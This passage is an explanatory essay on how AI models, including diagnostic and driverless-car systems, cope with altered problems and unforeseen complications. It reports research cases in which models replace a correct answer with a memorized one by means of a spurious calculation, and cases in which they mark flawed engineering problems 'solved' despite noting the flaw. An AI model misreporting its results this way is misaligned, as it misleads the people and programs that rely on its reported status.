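The strongest of these models, now long out of date, had almost no trouble with the first kind of change, but all of them did much worse on the second.

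In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table, someone picks three of them at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three are sitting in a row. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three neighbors, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three will speak in a set order, and the second speaker must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must still be in a row, but with the second speaker in the middle. That is true of two of the six possible orders, so the answer is a third of 1/12, or 1/36.

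Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the three had to be in a row, treated this as the whole condition, and answered 1/12. It answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts, and about three of its ten mistakes were of this type.

The altered problems also require harder mathematics, so brittleness does not explain the whole drop. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each model and attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized methods or assumptions that no longer applied. If 40 percent of all o1-mini's errors had this cause, it would explain about half of that model's drop, but 20 errors are too few for a precise estimate. Huang and colleagues expected this kind of error to become more prominent as models improved, because stronger models make fewer ordinary mistakes.

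Models sometimes calculate the correct answer to a changed problem, then replace it with the answer to the original. *ReverseMath* (2026) changed which quantity had to be calculated in each problem, and models sometimes gave the original answer anyway. In one case, the correct answer was −1 and the original answer had been 20. The model calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet could not be negative, and used a spurious calculation to reach 20. Models gave the original answer less often on newer sets of problems, which suggests that memorization is part of the cause, since older problems are more likely to have been in the training data.

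A worked example can mislead a model too. When Huang and colleagues first showed models the original problem and its solution, the large commercial models solved 24 to 40 percent of the altered problems they had previously failed. But the example also led them to fail many they had previously solved, and for most models the net gain was under 5 percent.

Programmers now face a similar problem with coding agents, which are language models that edit software largely on their own. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) gave such agents a memory of earlier work on the same project. On 76 tasks that the agents had reliably solved without a memory, it found 115 failed attempts in which a remembered solution had visibly shaped the mistake. Most often, an agent applied the old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage. In other attempts, the old solution relied on assumptions that did not fit the new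 task. Memory could only do harm on these tasks, so the count doesn't show whether it helps overall.

### Familiar symptoms, different patients

Tests with medical questions have produced similar results. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. All six models scored lower on these than on the original versions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 93 to 84 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81 to 43 percent.

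The result from Bedi and colleagues suggests that models depended partly on recognizing the expected answer. It is weaker evidence about how models handle complicated patients, because the patients in the questions had not changed. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned would have kept its score, because the medicine was the same. That standard is too strict, because a test taker looking for the best available treatment may reasonably hesitate to reject every option. No physicians took the altered test for comparison.

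*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 100 questions that combine familiar clues with a fact that rules out the familiar answer. One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which normally raises the concern of bleeding in the brain, but who was born without a brain. The correct response was to ask for more information, but GPT-4o still considered a brain bleed possible. In another question, about a patient whose limbs had been amputated, the model o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff, but no such cuff exists.

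The best model in that study, which tested models released by early 2025, scored 52 percent, while five physicians averaged 66 percent. A majority of the physicians got 20 of the questions wrong. Psychologists had described this failure in people long before anyone tested it in machines. They call it the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method comes to mind so readily that it blocks a better one.

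*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger test with 5,383 pairs of cases. The two patients in each pair share most symptoms but differ in the evidence that distinguishes two competing diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes. The main score is how often a system that diagnoses the first patient correctly gives the second patient the same diagnosis. This design is good for studying brittleness because it excludes cases that the system could not handle in the first place.

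Chen and colleagues tested 17 systems and found that the leading ones were accurate on the first patient in each pair but were often misled on the second. In more than 35 percent of the errors by GPT-5, a 2025 model, its reasoning did not mention the decisive evidence. In the rest, it mentioned the evidence but analyzed it too little or explained it away. Software wrote the altered cases, so some might have been ambiguous, but four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and approved 96 percent.

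### How far has the gap closed?

The closest thing to a repeat on recent models comes from engineering. In the fall of 2026, Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems (*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, 2026). Each pair had a valid problem and a version with one changed fact that made it impossible.

In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 millimeters. In the valid version, a gauge reading matches this, but in the flawed version the gauge shows that the end moved down by 2.84 millimeters. The models were not told that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and "cannot solve" was correct for the flawed version.

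| Model | Separate valid problems solved (of 25) | Flawed problems rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also rejected all 30. On this test, the best models no longer had the weakness, but some other models from the same year had it severely. Models that solved more problems were not always better at noticing bad ones. Opus 4.8 solved more problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected only a quarter as many bad ones.

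Three more of the recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, missed 12 of their 90 flawed problems between them, although all 12 replies pointed out the flaw. In 11 of these replies, the model then solved a corrected version and reported the original problem as "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the flaw, but a program that read only the status would not, so the safety of the reply could depend on the joint system that uses it.

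When Yang and Wang added "flawed" as a status on the report form and asked for the type of defect, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from 9. But it solved only 19 of the 30 valid problems in the pairs, down from 24. The model could evidently detect the flaws, but often did not look for them or report them unless prompted.

The related model Opus 5 was also inconsistent. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three runs, then only 12 in another run soon afterward with the same instructions. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the company had changed the model or whether its results normally vary this much. Either possibility is a problem for a hospital or engineering firm that relies on a single test of a model.

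The misses are limited evidence. Eight of the 12 came from the beam problem, where it is natural for an engineer to ignore a suspicious gauge. Impossible problems are also only one kind of complication, and the models had no access to engineering software.

Other evidence from 2026 is more favorable. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found nearly perfect accuracy on structured questions, with no detectable difference between published questions and new ones written by experts. If the models had mainly memorized published answers, they should have done worse on the new questions. On the hardest questions, however, models from different companies tended to give the same wrong answers, so asking a second model would be a poor check there.

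*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested models on problems about cause and effect, replacing familiar subjects with abstract ones, adding irrelevant material and varying the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning hardly changed across eight versions. Weaker models varied more, though many became more consistent when they wrote out their reasoning. As in *GSM-Symbolic*, none of these changes made the standard method wrong.

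Results from Mercor, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers, are less encouraging. On difficult medical questions with images, Opus 5 scored 79.8 percent on a published set and 64.1 percent on Mercor's new set, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 83.5 and 62.7 percent. The new questions may simply be harder, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that leading models scored close to the maximum on the main physics tests once experts corrected the grading. But the models still missed some questions. In one, about light from a sodium lamp passing through two slits, all four attempts used a wavelength that the question had explicitly excluded. In another, about a projectile that explodes in flight, all four used a standard argument about the center of mass, which describes the fragments at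 a single instant, even though these fragments could land at different times.

The evidence suggests that the best models now cope well with changes that shouldn't matter and catch most, but not all, of the changes that should. The gap is much narrower than in 2024, but the newer experiments used different problems, so the change can't be given as a single figure.

### Do hard published cases test unforeseen complications?

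Some of the strongest evidence that learned systems can handle more than standard cases comes from Microsoft. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that gets a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it reaches a diagnosis. Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It was right in 83 percent of them, compared with 36 percent for physicians with access to reference materials.

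MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third watches costs, and a fourth checks the work. The fifth, the challenger, looks for evidence against the diagnosis the others favor, as someone new to a case does for a team that has settled on the wrong answer.

凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes a case that MAI-DxO diagnosed correctly and GPT-5 on its own did not. The patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 concentrated on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests, and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, tested for vitamin C, and diagnosed scurvy.

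One case chosen for a paper can't show how much the five roles contribute. Сизов (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, writes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the roles added a further benefit.

A case can involve a rare disease without being complicated in the sense used here. A patient with all the signs of scurvy is a textbook case for a system that has learned what scurvy looks like, even if most doctors never see one. The example is harder because the most prominent symptoms, the falls and the weak legs, suggest something else. Many published cases probably have this structure, since journals favor surprising cases. A system that always followed the most common association would do badly on such a collection, so MAI-DxO's score of 83 percent is good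 evidence that it does more than that.

The same selection creates a different problem, because a system that leaned toward rare diseases might do well on published puzzles and badly in an ordinary clinic. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised this concern about an earlier version of the test, in which the system scored 85 percent and 21 physicians, who were not allowed to look anything up, scored 19.9 percent. The newer study partly addresses this concern. On cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

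Published cases still leave out some of the complications that matter in a hospital. By the time a journal prints a case, the diagnosis is known, and the record usually contains the findings that support it. A doctor on a ward may have a blood sample labelled with the wrong patient's name, or a patient who has been taking a relative's pills without telling anyone. Such complications are hard to foresee partly because they don't appear in published records.

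The study also had no matched pairs like those Chen and colleagues used. Researchers could give MAI-DxO the scurvy case again with the same symptoms, but with a normal vitamin C level and a new medicine that causes bleeding. If the system still diagnosed scurvy, its success on the original case would look more like pattern recognition. If it changed its answer, Microsoft would have much better evidence that the system responds to the decisive facts. Researchers could also report separate scores for cases that appeared after a model's training ended, which the model cannot have memorized.

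The comparison with physicians also needs care because they were generalists working alone, while hospitals normally refer cases this difficult to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not measure patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned. Eighty-three percent is still not a bad score, but it is better evidence of how the system handles difficult diagnoses than of how it handles wrong or incomplete records.

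### Driverless cars and closed freeways

In November 2026, California barred Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. Another incident involved highway patrol cars on Highway 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo complied and also stopped freeway rides in other states, but kept running its cars on city streets.

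Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a Waymo car trying to get past a traffic break, in which police use their own cars to hold back the traffic behind them. The incident fits the familiar pattern of a standard response and a complicating factor. Passing slow vehicles is normally reasonable on a freeway, but it is wrong when they are police cars deliberately blocking the road.

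Construction closures were a known problem. Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but they happened again. Press reports do not explain why the cars entered the closure. The software may have failed to recognize the barriers, misjudged where the open lanes were, or relied on an outdated map, and only some of these would count as brittleness.

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's finding that over 271 million driverless miles its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. This is a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance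 Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

This record is consistent with the ban. Waymo's two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance and that its cars had about 185. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars also drove a few miles near unusual closures and had injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate.

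| Share of miles near unusual closures | Additional injury crashes | Overall reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 103 | 72% |

A car could be 100 times as dangerous as a human driver in these places and still keep its excellent average, as long as it rarely went there. A near miss with a road crew would not affect the average, because the statistic includes only crashes with injuries.

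Averages can also hide less extreme differences. In the Insurance Institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 percent below in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent below in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). The overall record could also hide a difference between freeways and city streets. Freeways may have contributed little to that record, because Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

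Human drivers enter work zones too, so the closures do not prove that Waymo's cars are worse than people near roadwork. A fair comparison would measure how often each group enters a work zone per closure passed. But a fleet has a disadvantage because cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake in the same place, as three did here. When a human driver misreads a set of cones, the next driver may well read them correctly.

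California's restriction applies only to freeways, which makes sense if the cars are safe on ordinary streets and unreliable near freeway closures. It will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. A convincing demonstration would include closure layouts that are new to the software, because the fix in May presumably worked on the ones Waymo already knew about.
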